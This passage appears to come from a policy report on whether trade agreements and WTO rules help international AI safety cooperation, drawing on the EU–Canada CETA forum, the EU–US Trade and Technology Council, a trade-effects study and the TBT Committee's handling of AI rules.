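The gap is smaller than it looks. The dataset that Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller describe has 477 agreements since 2000. If that were the total in every case, 2% would be about 10 agreements and 2.5% about 12, while 16 and 18 agreements would be 3.4% and 3.8%. The counts would then range from about 10 to 18. But the real totals differ. The WTO's list of agreements in force has fewer than 400, so 2% of it would be no more than eight.

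The remaining differences probably come from what each researcher included:

- **Passing mentions.** The China–Mauritius agreement counts if any mention is enough, but not if there must be an article on AI.
- **Other names for AI.** Someone searching article titles would miss the UK–India agreement, because its title refers only to emerging technologies. The EU–Singapore footnote is even easier to miss.
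- **Amendments and unusual treaties.** The UK–Singapore digital economy agreement amends an older trade agreement, so researchers could count it separately or not at all. DEPA has no tariff cuts, and some lists of trade agreements leave out treaties like that.
- **Dates.** A count from early 2025 would be too early for the UK–India and EU–Singapore agreements.

The share of agreements that mention AI also depends on which ones could reasonably have done so, since few negotiators would have thought of AI in 2005. Only 149 of the 477 agreements have a dedicated chapter on digital trade, and the 18 that mention AI would be about 12% of those.

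These figures cover any mention of AI, not just AI safety. None of the five agreements in the table commits its parties to joint safety research or joint evaluation. One of the other agreements might, but that would be surprising, because negotiators tend to reuse wording from earlier treaties.

ASEAN's agreement will add only one to any of these counts, although it will cover eleven countries, or 55 pairs of trading partners.

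## Does non-binding cooperation in a trade agreement change anything?

The AI promises in recent trade agreements are too new and too vague to have left much of a record. Cooperation chapters on other subjects have a longer one, and one of the best documented is in the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada, which has applied provisionally since September 2017. Experience with that chapter suggests that non-binding cooperation can change what regulators do, but mostly when they already have a specific job to do together.

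### How a cooperation chapter works after signature

CETA's chapter on regulatory cooperation works roughly like this:

1. Each side names a contact point, an office that finds the right regulators at home and passes on messages. Canada's is in its foreign ministry and the EU's is in the Commission's industry department.
2. Officials collect ideas from regulators, companies and campaigners.
3. A committee called the Regulatory Cooperation Forum meets about once a year, with a senior official from each side in the chair.
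4. The two sides publish an annual work plan. A topic becomes a formal item only if both agree on its scope, aims and activities.
5. The regulators do the work, through calls, shared documents and sometimes coordinated tests.
6. The forum publishes the results, briefs outside groups and reports to the Joint Committee, which oversees the whole agreement. Unfinished work usually goes into the next plan.

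Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* lists joint risk assessments, shared research programmes and exchanges of non-public information as possible cooperation activities, all of which would be useful for AI safety. But either side "may refuse to cooperate or may withdraw from cooperation", and should be prepared to explain why if it does.

Trade agreements usually exempt their cooperation chapters from dispute settlement. CETA does not, but an exemption would change little, because each government is free to refuse to cooperate and so can't easily breach the chapter. A few duties are firmer. For example, the two sides "shall periodically exchange information" about planned regulations.

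### The EU–Canada forum since 2018

The EU and Canada asked the public for ideas in early 2018 and received 26 responses in Europe and close to 40 in Canada, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2019), the forum's first detailed work plan. The forum first met in December 2018, nearly 15 months after CETA took effect, and adopted five topics. Officials had considered which topics were ready for cooperation and left out those that other committees already covered, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint report* (2018). They added more topics in 2020.

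| Topic | Raised at the forum | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alerts about dangerous products** | December 2018 | Regular exchange began in June 2019 and continues | 6 months |
| **Sunscreen imports** | December 2018 | Canada stopped retesting European sunscreen, first in a pilot and then by regulation in July 2020 | About 1½ years |
| **Inspections of drug factories in other countries** | December 2018 | Each side began accepting the other's inspections in April 2021 | Over 2 years |
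| **Cybersecurity of connected devices** | December 2018 | Dropped in 2020 | Under 2 years |
| **Animal welfare** | December 2018 | Exchanges of information and a joint statement; closed in January 2025 | 6 years |
| **Medicines for children** | February 2020 | Canada launched a pilot in February 2024; closed that autumn | Over 4 years |
| **Wood pellet boilers** | February 2020 | A Canadian standard based on the European one, due in autumn 2026 | Over 6 years |

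The product alerts are probably the forum's best result. Canada and the EU each keep a database of unsafe consumer products, and CETA names both. CETA required the two sides to agree on what they would exchange and how they would protect confidential information. A committee had a year to approve the arrangement, unless the two sides extended the deadline, and approved it about two months after that year ended.

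From January to the start of December 2025, Canada's health ministry sent 1,398 cases to the European system and received 4,500 notifications, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2025). The regulators also coordinated tests of children's high chairs, and the Commission gave Canada access to its data and test results.

This is close to what the Paris signatories want for AI incidents, but it is an easier problem. Regulators have decades of experience with unsafe high chairs, while they still have no common definition of an AI incident.

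The work on drug factories is a good model for recognising foreign evaluations. Under a 1998 agreement, Canada and the EU already accepted inspections of factories on each other's territory. To extend this to factories elsewhere, officials first compared how each side inspected abroad, and they started exchanging certificates only after concluding that their approaches were similar. They finished about a year later than planned, partly because of the pandemic.

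European officials also gave their Canadian counterparts internal documents on how they review plans for testing medicines on children. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint report* (2025), the documents were "integral" to Canada's pilot. Safety institutes could share their unpublished evaluation procedures in much the same way.

The sunscreen result is more modest than it looks. Canada ended the retesting, but it still regulates as drugs some products that the EU treats as cosmetics. In early 2026 officials were still discussing the differences and concluded that Canada could not immediately fast-track approval of ingredients that block ultraviolet light (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). Canada also extended the exemption to anti-dandruff shampoo, but it did so through regulatory changes connected with its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, according to Global Affairs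 Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2021). The forum had wanted this change but was probably not solely responsible for it.

### What did the forum do about AI?

Canada and the EU's work on the security of connected devices was the closest to AI of their topics, and the first to fail. In 2019 they planned to compare their policies, discuss certification and labelling, and write a short joint paper by December. They noted in the plan that data from these devices was helping companies to develop AI. By February 2020 officials wanted to move towards privacy and data protection instead. By that October they had stopped the work because of "changes in policy priorities", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2020).

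AI returned as a topic of cooperation through the standards bodies. Canada's standards council and its two European counterparts have had a cooperation agreement since 2012, and since 2020 they have also worked together under the forum. In May 2025 the Canadian council held a workshop on AI standards, where the chair of the European committee on AI standards spoke. Canadian experts also observe that committee, which is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

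The closest the two sides came to a joint AI project was a Canadian proposal in March 2025 to develop a standard together on "Accessible and Equitable AI Systems". It would have built on a Canadian standard and aimed to prevent harm to vulnerable people, including people with disabilities. Neither the forum's results for 2025 nor its original plan for 2026 mentions the proposal. The two sides also postponed a session on digital subjects, including AI, from 2025 to 2026.

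The original 2026 plan had only two formal items, consumer product safety and charging for heavy electric vehicles (Global Affairs Canada, *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum*, 2026). AI had no item of its own at the May meeting (Global Affairs Canada, *Agenda*, 2026). In July the EU and Canada added environmental permitting and geospatial data governance (MLex, *EU and Canada add EV charging, permitting to CETA regulatory cooperation agenda*, 2026).

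A committee may pay more attention to AI when a legal decision depends on its discussions. Under the Windsor Framework, part of Britain's withdrawal arrangements with the EU, Northern Ireland follows some EU rules on goods. When the EU passes a law that might be added to those rules, either side can request a formal exchange of views. By May 2026 officials had finished this exchange on the AI Act and were preparing to report to a higher committee, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). The EU–Canada forum has never had such a defined question to answer on AI.

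### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States tried cooperating on AI without a treaty. They set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, where senior ministers and commissioners met, with officials meeting in working groups in between.

The Council's main AI project was a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. In the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials listed four tasks: agree on terminology, share information between experts, eventually build a shared collection of metrics and tools, and keep assessing risks. Each side kept "full autonomy", and the Council would not write standards itself.

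Three expert groups started work in May 2023. They compared EU and US work on AI standards and produced a list of 65 terms, with European and American interpretations and shared definitions. Experts added 13 terms and amended 24 for the second edition, according to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The glossary matters because governments can't compare test results or incident reports if they use the same words for different things.

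In April 2024 the EU's AI Office and the U.S. AI Safety Institute promised a regular dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), from the Council's sixth and last ministerial meeting, also described joint research on using AI for problems such as extreme weather and emergency response.

After the American election that November, officials in an EU working group expected the work on standards to go on but were unsure whether there was still the "political will" to continue the Council, according to minutes obtained by Euronews (2024). In March 2025 the Polish Institute of International Affairs wrote in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that the new administration would probably ignore the Council without formally abolishing it. That is more or less what happened.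 The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community* describes the format as "no longer active" and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date for its online forum. MLex reported that by spring 2026 the two sides were discussing a new dialogue on disputed digital rules.

Opinions differ on how much the Council achieved. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* argues that the working groups made gradual progress on technical issues, especially where neither side had clear rules yet. PISM calls the Council's successes limited, though it credits the Council with better information exchange and a more unified approach to AI terms. For AI safety, the useful published results were mostly a vocabulary and plans for more talks. Both sides joined the Network in November 2024, so some cooperation on evaluation continued after the Council.

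A treaty might have made the Council last longer. CETA requires the forum to meet at least once a year "unless the Parties decide otherwise", so under its terms one government can't end the meetings alone. The forum has met eight times since 2018, but relations between Canada and the EU have been fairly good throughout. A hostile government could still send a junior official with nothing to offer. Although the treaty kept the forum going, cybersecurity did not stay on its agenda.

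### Do soft AI provisions increase trade?

The main statistical evidence on soft provisions comes from trade. Sisto and van der Marel, in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a 2025 study from the think tank ECIPE, asked whether AI-related provisions increase trade in sectors that use a lot of AI, and whether it matters if the provisions are binding. (PTAs are preferential trade agreements, another name for trade agreements.)

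They used the same dataset of digital trade provisions that Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller describe, in an earlier version. They chose 22 types of provision that could affect AI and found 537 examples in 137 agreements, or about four per agreement. Of these, 60% were binding and 40% were not. The provisions fell into five groups:

- customs duties on digital products;
- data protection;
- the movement and storage of data;
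- newer subjects, such as data sharing, interoperability, standards and AI itself;
- intellectual property, including source code and algorithms.

The researchers counted a sector as using a lot of AI if the share of its firms using at least one AI technology was at or above the median in 2021 European survey data. This loose definition includes real estate and wood and paper products, but the results were largely the same with a stricter cut-off that excluded them.

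They then used a gravity model, the standard tool for this kind of question. In its simplest form:

**trade between two countries = a constant × (size of one economy × size of the other) ÷ distance**

Countries trade more with each other when their economies are larger and closer together. Economists use a model based on this pattern to predict how much two countries would trade without an agreement, and then look for a difference when they sign one.

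Sisto and van der Marel used a more demanding version. They controlled for anything that affected all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance or a common language, and for each pair's own trend in trade. What remained was roughly this:

**trade = exp(a × agreement + b × depth + controls)**

"Agreement" is 1 if the two countries have an agreement with such provisions and 0 if they don't. "Depth" measures how many of the provisions the agreement contains, on a scale from 0 to 1. For binding provisions, *a* was −0.026 and *b* was 0.150. At full depth, these add up to 0.124, and exp(0.124) is about 1.132, so trade is 13.2% higher than it would otherwise be. For non-binding provisions, the increase was 11.8%.

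These figures are for an agreement at the top of the scale. By the same arithmetic, an agreement with binding provisions half as deep would increase trade by only about 5%.

The researchers also checked whether the results held up when they changed the method:

| Method | Binding provisions | Non-binding provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 13.2% more trade | 11.8% more trade |
| Data from every fourth year | Similar, still significant | Similar, still significant |
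| Adding past or future values of depth | No longer significant | No longer significant |
| All sectors, weighted by their use of AI | 12.5–13.5% more trade | About 8.5% more trade |

Even in the main model, both results were significant only at the 10% level. If the provisions had no effect, chance would produce results this strong up to one time in ten. Many economists would want that to be no more than one in twenty. The results in the last row were much more statistically significant, but the researchers got those percentages by multiplying an effect of around 1% by 12.17, the average number of digital agreements per country. This makes them hard to compare with the effect of a single agreement.

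Whether binding or non-binding provisions had an effect seemed to depend on their subject. Binding provisions on customs duties or data protection had a significant effect. Non-binding provisions on data flows or the newer subjects had an effect, though the result for the newer subjects weakened when the researchers controlled for each country's data rules. Provisions on intellectual property had no significant effect in either form.

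### What does that say about AI safety?

The study provides very little direct evidence on whether cooperation on AI safety in a trade agreement changes anything. Most of the provisions it covers concern customs duties, data or intellectual property, and a government could adopt all of them without discussing the risks of AI. The trade data also end in 2020, the year governments signed the first full AI articles, so those articles had almost no time to influence the results.

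More trade is also a poor measure of safer AI. If two governments agreed to delay the release of a dangerous model until its developer fixed it, trade in AI services might fall while safety improved. A clause that made it easier to sell untested models could increase trade and make AI less safe.

The study is more useful as evidence that unenforceable promises can matter. Companies may invest more when two governments signal that they intend to keep their data rules compatible, even if neither could sue the other. Sisto and van der Marel suggest using non-binding tools while countries are still working out their rules, and binding ones where norms are mature. This seems sensible for AI, though their results don't test it.

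The results could also arise because countries that expect to trade more negotiate deeper agreements. The controls for each pair's history and trend reduce this problem, and the researchers found no sign of an effect before the provisions existed. But they acknowledge they can't fully rule it out, partly because their data on AI use come from the end of the period. Agreements with many soft provisions also often contain many binding ones, which makes it harder to separate their effects.

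### Would these countries have cooperated anyway?

The same problem affects any claim that an AI clause leads to cooperation on safety. Governments sign such clauses with countries they already trust and would probably work with anyway.

Comparing pairs of countries with and without an AI clause can overstate the clause's effect. Suppose six of ten pairs with a clause run joint tests, compared with six of thirty pairs without one. The rates are 60% and 20%, but if five of the six testing pairs with a clause had started before they signed it, the clauses could have prompted at most one pair to begin.

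Real cases look a lot like this. Australia and Singapore were already cooperating on AI before they signed their digital economy agreement. The EU and Canada had older agreements on drug inspections and standards, and a 2004 framework for regulatory cooperation that CETA replaced. CETA's forum mostly helped them extend work they had already begun.

The case that non-binding cooperation changes anything would be more convincing if two safety institutes with little previous contact began a project, and their records showed that a trade committee had introduced them or helped to get the project approved. Researchers could also count joint tests, staff exchanges and incident alerts before and after governments signed a clause, and compare the changes with those in similar pairs of countries that didn't sign one. With so few AI clauses, this would give only a rough answer for now.

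### The case for soft commitments

**Non-binding provisions keep officials in contact.** Go and colleagues found that regulators often talk a lot before they agree to recognise each other's rules, but afterwards mainly when something goes wrong. Scheduled meetings help keep them talking. They also let officials ask why work has stopped, and under CETA a government that withdraws from cooperation should be prepared to explain why.

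**They can build trust.** The product safety regulators began with alerts, moved on to joint work on heavy metals in children's jewellery, and later shared their high chair data. Growing trust could explain this sequence, though the regulators may simply have become better organised. AI evaluators would probably also need to start with something less sensitive than a working jailbreak.

**Cooperation chapters may help officials get money.** An official who wants staff for a joint project can point to a treaty commitment. This is plausible, but the evidence for it from CETA is weak. CETA's cooperation chapter provides no budget, and in 2025 the standards bodies delayed their work on the environment partly because of limited resources.

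**Non-binding cooperation can lead to firmer rules.** Canada turned the sunscreen pilot into regulation, and the EU and Canada turned an optional exchange of inspection certificates into a regular one. In both cases regulators tried something on a small scale and then made it permanent, an approach that would suit AI testing.

### The case against

The strongest objection is that soft commitments depend on political interest and do little to create it. In a 2016 study for Greenpeace, the Ecologic Institute called regulatory cooperation under CETA "to some extent a journey with no clear destination", and noted that results largely depend on the political environment. The cybersecurity work and the Trade and Technology Council both ended after political priorities changed.

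Progress can also be very slow. Boilers from Europe that meet the European standard can't be installed in Canada unless they also meet a Canadian one. Officials raised this in 2020, but Canada's provinces regulate boilers, so the federal government could only bring people together and encourage them to agree. A six-year delay, which may be tolerable for boilers, would be too long for AI evaluations.

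Meetings can also make governments look active when they are doing little. The forum's reports list workshops, calls and awareness campaigns alongside real changes in regulation, so readers have to separate them. A draft evaluation of CETA was more favourable: it credited the forum with notable results, including the work on drug inspections and jewellery, and found that early fears about regulatory burdens had not come true.

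On balance, non-binding commitments seem worth having if they require few resources and give regulators a defined task. The product alerts had two named databases, confidentiality rules and a deadline, while the cybersecurity work had a broad subject and a list of conversations. The AI articles that governments have signed so far look more like the cybersecurity work.

Canada and the EU may soon have a chance to do better. The March 2026 agenda of CETA's Joint Committee included AI and the launch of negotiations for a separate digital trade agreement, according to Global Affairs Canada (2026). Canada's safety institute and the EU's AI Office already work together in the Network, so negotiators could ask both bodies which task would benefit from a treaty before writing the clause.

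## What do World Trade Organization rules add?

Canada and the EU would have to negotiate before their treaty gave them a joint task on AI, but they already have duties to each other under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that could apply to AI testing. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and the EU. Its most relevant treaty is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which governs product rules, standards and conformity assessment. It took effect in 1995 and doesn't mention AI.

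### One testing rule, step by step

Suppose Canada proposes that nobody may release a frontier model there until an approved tester has measured how much it helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models that score above a set level would need extra safeguards before release. Canada has no such rule, and it is unclear whether the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement covers AI models, but this example assumes it does.

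The safety requirement would be a "technical regulation", a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics, which comes under Article 2. The test would be a conformity assessment procedure, which comes under Articles 5 and 6. Canada would have to:

1. **Notify the draft (Articles 2.9 and 5.6).** This applies if the rule may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard. Canada tells the WTO secretariat which products the rule covers and why, while it can still make changes, and sends the text to any member that asks. If an urgent safety or security problem arises, it can adopt the rule first and notify it immediately afterwards (Articles 2.10 and 5.7).
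2. **Take comments (Articles 2.9.4 and 5.6.4).** Members normally get at least 60 days. Canada must discuss their comments if they ask and take them into account, but it doesn't have to agree. A member that is still unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, which meets three times a year under Article 13.
3. **Treat foreign and Canadian models alike (Articles 2.1 and 5.1.1).** It couldn't test OpenAI's models and exempt those of Cohere, a Canadian developer.
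4. **Restrict trade no more than necessary (Articles 2.2 and 5.1.2).** If Canada made developers bring their models to a laboratory in Ottawa, South Korea could argue that a remote test would work just as well.
5. **Use relevant international standards (Articles 2.4 and 5.4).** Canada can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose.
6. **Accept foreign test results whenever possible (Article 6.1).** This applies even if the foreign test is different, as long as Canada is satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.
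7. **Limit retesting (Article 5.2.7).** If a developer changes a model that has already passed, Canada may repeat only as much of the test as it needs to be confident that the model still meets the rule.

Most of this seems compatible with serious safety testing. The legitimate aims in Article 2.2 include human health or safety and national security, and Canada may weigh the harm that doing nothing could cause. Article 5.2.7 would even help, because developers update their models often and nobody has enough testers to start over each time.

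The WTO duty to accept foreign test results is limited. If Canada isn't satisfied with a Korean test, it can refuse the result. Korea could ask for an explanation, which has some value, but it would need a separate agreement for Canada to recognize its tests reliably.

### Which standards count?

If Canada's safety requirement follows a relevant international standard and has one of the aims named in Article 2.2, Article 2.5 presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This gives governments a good reason to base their rules on common standards. But a WTO panel interpreted the presumption narrowly in a dispute about Australia's plain cigarette packaging. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that a rule must be "in accordance with" the standard, and that borrowing parts of it isn't enough.

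There are few international standards to follow for frontier models so far. The main international committee on AI standards had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more, but they mostly cover subjects such as terminology, risk management and governance.

The Network's July 2026 guide to evaluation is much closer to what Canada would need, but it would probably not count as an international standard under the TBT Agreement. The agreement doesn't list approved standards bodies, but WTO members have agreed on principles for them, including that membership should be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. In a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body looked at whether any country that wanted to join the standards body would automatically be invited. The Network has stayed at ten members since its launch.

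The Network could avoid this problem by submitting the parts of its guide that change more slowly, such as those on record-keeping and reporting, to a standards body that is open to everyone. Those parts would then have more weight in trade law.

Open membership doesn't guarantee equal influence either. More than 70% of WTO members are low- or middle-income economies, but only 38% of the participants in this AI standards work come from developing economies, according to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025).

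### Is an AI model a product?

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which requires much less of regulators. No WTO panel has decided which agreement applies to an AI model.

**The case for calling it a product** starts with the Appellate Body's definition of a technical regulation, which must apply to an identifiable product, set out that product's characteristics, and be compulsory. Canada's imagined rule arguably meets all three conditions. In a dispute about palm oil, a panel accepted that a biofuel's eligibility to count as renewable energy could be a product characteristic, so perhaps being safe enough to release could be one too. Governments have also acted as if the TBT Agreement covers AI rules. The EU notified its AI Act to the TBT Committee, even though the Act covers software that isn't part of any physical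 object.

The case for calling AI a service is that a chatbot's user never receives the model. They send text to a computer, often in another country, and get text back. In one dispute, WTO judges applied GATS to online gambling, and using a model remotely looks fairly similar.

Which treaty applies may depend on how the model reaches the user. A model inside a car or a robot is part of a product, while one that people can reach only through a website looks most like a service. A model that people download and run themselves is somewhere in between. A single testing rule could therefore fall under both treaties, depending on how each developer releases its model.

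The difference would matter to Canada's trading partners:

| | If the model is a product (TBT Agreement) | If it is a service (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The draft, before adoption | New laws, at least once a year, in sectors the country has promised to open (Article III) |
| **Comments on drafts** | Canada must consider them | No duty in GATS itself |
| **Avoiding unnecessary barriers** | Applies to all technical regulations and tests | Weaker, and limited to sectors the country has promised to open (Article VI) |
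| **Foreign approvals** | Accept test results whenever possible | May recognise a supplier's foreign licences or certificates (Article VII) |

These rules apply only to sectors that a member has opened, and most members have not opened services that use a lot of AI. According to the WTO, only 20% of members have made full commitments to open their markets in these services, 23% have made partial commitments, and about 56% have made none. Among low-income members, almost 80% have made none.

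Governments also report far fewer rules on services than on goods. By July 2025, the WTO's services council had received 811 notifications in total, 90 of them on digital regulation. The TBT Committee had received more than 61,000 by late 2025, about 75 times as many.

Even if a model is a product, some safety rules might fall outside the TBT Agreement. A rule about what a model will help users do describes the product fairly directly, but a rule that a developer must guard its model weights or protect whistleblowers is about the company and might not affect the finished model. In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and a product's characteristics, but it declined to say exactly where the limit was.

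Governments have mostly avoided the question of whether AI falls under WTO rules for goods or for services. Da Fonseca Azevedo found that the EU notified its AI Act under a code for information technology, while Kenya notified its AI code of practice under one for electrical machinery. In 2003, South Korea argued that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), but governments have stopped making this kind of objection in recent years, according to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025).

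A ruling could take a long time. The Appellate Body stopped working at the end of the 2010s, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing. This may not matter much for safety, because a government can notify a draft AI rule without deciding how to classify a model, and nobody is likely to object to the openness. The classification would become important if one government tried to force another to weaken or drop its rule.

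### How much of the TBT Committee's work is about AI?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules add very little, although the answer depends on which measures are counted. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024, about 0.9% of the 54,643 notifications the committee had received. AI rules are only part of that total, which also includes measures on drones, 5G equipment and internet-connected devices. The WTO described notifications that explicitly address AI as "still limited" in 2025, when members submitted a record 5,206 notifications on all subjects, according to Business and Maritime West Africa.

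Digital subjects take up a larger share of the trade concerns. Lachmann counted 47 digital concerns up to summer 2025, about 5% of the 874 raised in the committee by then. Many were about cybersecurity.

Other figures can make AI look more prominent than it is. The WTO counts 71 concerns about "AI-related goods" across its committees, including 38 in the TBT Committee, but these goods include chips, semiconductors, gallium and germanium. A dispute over exports of a metal used in chips has very little to do with whether a model is safe.

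### What happened when China questioned the EU's AI Act?

The EU notified its draft AI Act on 11 November 2021, and China raised a trade concern about it in March 2022. China's main points and the EU's answers were:

- **The definition of an AI system.** China found it too broad. The EU said that it had to be broad enough to cover later technology, and that it was based on the OECD's definition.
- **Source code.** China wanted the EU to remove regulators' right to see a system's source code. The EU replied that regulators would need to give reasons for each request and would use the power to check high-risk systems.
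- **Testing and fines.** In later meetings, China questioned the procedures for checking systems and asked whether the fines were proportionate. The EU said that the fines followed the model of its data protection law.

China eventually stopped asking for a different definition, even though the EU had hardly changed it. Lachmann concludes that the EU clarified its rules for others without taking much input from them. Da Fonseca Azevedo also calls the discussions superficial, but she is more hopeful about the committee. She thinks members should make better use of it before they write new trade rules for AI.

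China had more than two years to comment before the Act became law. But the draft that the EU notified in 2021 didn't include the duties most important for frontier AI, those on general-purpose models. European legislators added them later. Notifying early gives other governments a real chance to influence a rule, but the text they discuss may leave out the part they would care about most.

Governments have talked past each other more over China's Cybersecurity Law and Encryption Law than over the AI Act. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised concerns about the first 26 times and the second 27 times, often by referring back to their earlier statements. There have been some successes. For example, China abandoned a proposed rule on the security of insurers' computer systems after other members objected, although it is hard to know how much the committee contributed.

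Political importance seems to explain much of the difference. A government may correct a confusing label or postpone a deadline, but it is unlikely to rewrite a law that it regards as a major achievement or a matter of national security, and it will often regard frontier AI rules as both. All but one of the 47 digital concerns involved China, the EU or the United States, and smaller developing countries hardly took part.

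It is also hard to measure how often the committee resolves concerns. When Lachmann was writing, members had officially recorded only 25 of its 886 concerns as fully or partly resolved, and none of the 25 was digital. The real number is probably much higher, because members rarely report resolutions. The WTO's Council for Trade in Goods started asking members to report them, and by May 2026 they had reported 35% of its 241 concerns as at least partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). That figure is only a rough guide to the committee's record, because the council handles different cases.

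### Talks on standards, and voluntary notification

The TBT Committee also holds thematic sessions, where officials, standards bodies and companies discuss a subject rather than dispute a particular country's rule. A session in November 2023 covered regulatory cooperation and emerging technologies. Only one of the eight sessions in 2025 dealt with AI. It was scheduled for 11 November, on international standards for AI and machine learning, along with semiconductors and GPS, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

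The committee held its 100th meeting a year later, on 10–13 November 2026. Members discussed 79 trade concerns and adopted guidelines to make it easier to share information voluntarily through notifications, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Thematic sessions that week covered the development of standards, interoperable data standards and 3D printing.

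The guidelines could be more useful for AI than another session would have been. Governments that aren't sure whether a model is a product, or whether their rule is compulsory, could notify the rule voluntarily. China has already done something similar. When members questioned its rules on insurers' computer systems, it argued that data transfers were outside the TBT Agreement and that it had notified the rules only "to show good will". Voluntary notices wouldn't give other governments new legal rights, but would let them see the text.

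### The Electronic Commerce Agreement

About 90 WTO members took part in negotiations on newer rules for digital trade. The negotiations produced a text in July 2024, but several large economies, including the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, did not endorse it. The resulting Electronic Commerce Agreement now has 67 participants, or 40% of the WTO's membership.

The agreement covers electronic signatures, contracts, payments and similar subjects. AI isn't among them. The subjects that come closest are:

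- cybersecurity, which could matter when people use models for attacks;
- consumer protection and personal data protection, which could apply to companies that sell AI services;
- open government data, which developers could use for training;
- transparency and cooperation, which could give officials a reason to discuss their AI rules.

Da Fonseca Azevedo doubts that the agreement clearly applies to technologies such as AI, because it covers "trade by electronic means" without defining electronic means. The participants also left out data flows and source code, which were too hard to agree on. This may help safety regulators, because other governments have fewer grounds under the agreement to object if a country wants developers to keep test records within its borders.

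The agreement isn't part of WTO law because the participants don't have the consent of the whole membership, which they need to add it. They have announced interim arrangements instead, with their own committee and some support from the WTO's staff. India and Pakistan objected, and on 14–15 July 2026 the United States and Brazil also questioned the arrangements in the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial meetings. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the argument.

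Pakistan objected to a group of members using the WTO's director-general and secretariat without asking the other members, though it had no problem with the agreement's contents. India also asked what legal basis the new committee had. Singapore and China defended the arrangements, and the director-general said her role as keeper of the ratification documents was lawful. The group sent written answers to India's questions on 24 September.

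AI safety negotiators should take this dispute seriously, because an agreement on testing frontier models has very little chance of becoming part of WTO law if one on electronic signatures can't do so after years of work.

### What does the end of the duty ban change?

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed the ban many times, but it had lapsed by October 2026. A two-day General Council meeting ended without a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

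In principle, a country could now charge a tariff when someone downloads a foreign model, unless it has promised not to in another agreement. The Electronic Commerce Agreement has its own provisions on these tariffs, but they would help only its participants. Tariffs could make AI more expensive, but they wouldn't directly affect how anyone tests it.

Charging customs duties on downloaded AI models could make it harder for a government to argue that its safety rules for those models fall outside the TBT Agreement. That argument depends on treating the models as services, and customs duties normally apply to goods.

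### What can safety institutes use?

The WTO's main advantage is its reach. China, India and Brazil don't belong to the Network, but they sit on the TBT Committee, where China has questioned the EU about its AI law at meeting after meeting. Few other forums give governments a regular right to question each other's rules. A regulator can learn that another country is planning a test, ask how it will work, and suggest changes before the rule is final.

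But the duty to notify applies only to compulsory rules. Britain tests models by agreement with developers, and the American framework is voluntary and partly classified, so neither government clearly has to notify anything. Much of the most advanced testing is therefore outside the notification system and will stay there unless those governments pass binding laws or choose to notify voluntarily.

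The committee also deals with rules and standards, and doesn't run tests or fund research. Its members are trade officials and it publishes its minutes, so working jailbreaks shouldn't be shared there. It meets only three times a year, which is too infrequent for responding to an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. Safety institutes still need their own channels for joint research, sensitive findings and emergencies.

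Governments could make better use of WTO notifications of draft rules. The WTO's ePing platform sends alerts about new notifications, including those on AI. Suppose Brazil proposed a compulsory test based on a benchmark that every leading model already passes. Britain's AI Security Institute could see the draft through ePing, explain the problem to the British officials who handle comments on technical barriers to trade, and suggest a harder test. Brazil might ignore the advice, but sending it would take a few days of work and wouldn't require a new treaty.

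## Can trade rules obstruct safety testing?

WTO rules mostly affect how a government introduces a test, but some newer trade agreements also limit what it can make a developer hand over. The main obstacles are source-code clauses, which stop a government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of market access. These clauses could obstruct some safety tests, especially in North America, but they probably don't cover model weights and test records, which testers usually want more.

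### What does a source-code clause forbid?

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into instructions. A frontier model's source code includes the programs used to train and run it. Under a typical trade agreement clause, neither government may require a company from the other country to transfer or give access to its source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using its software.

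Software companies wanted this rule because some governments demanded source code from foreign firms as a condition of doing business, and the firms feared that local competitors would get it. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* notes that American trade officials saw such demands as part of the wider problem of forced technology transfer in China.

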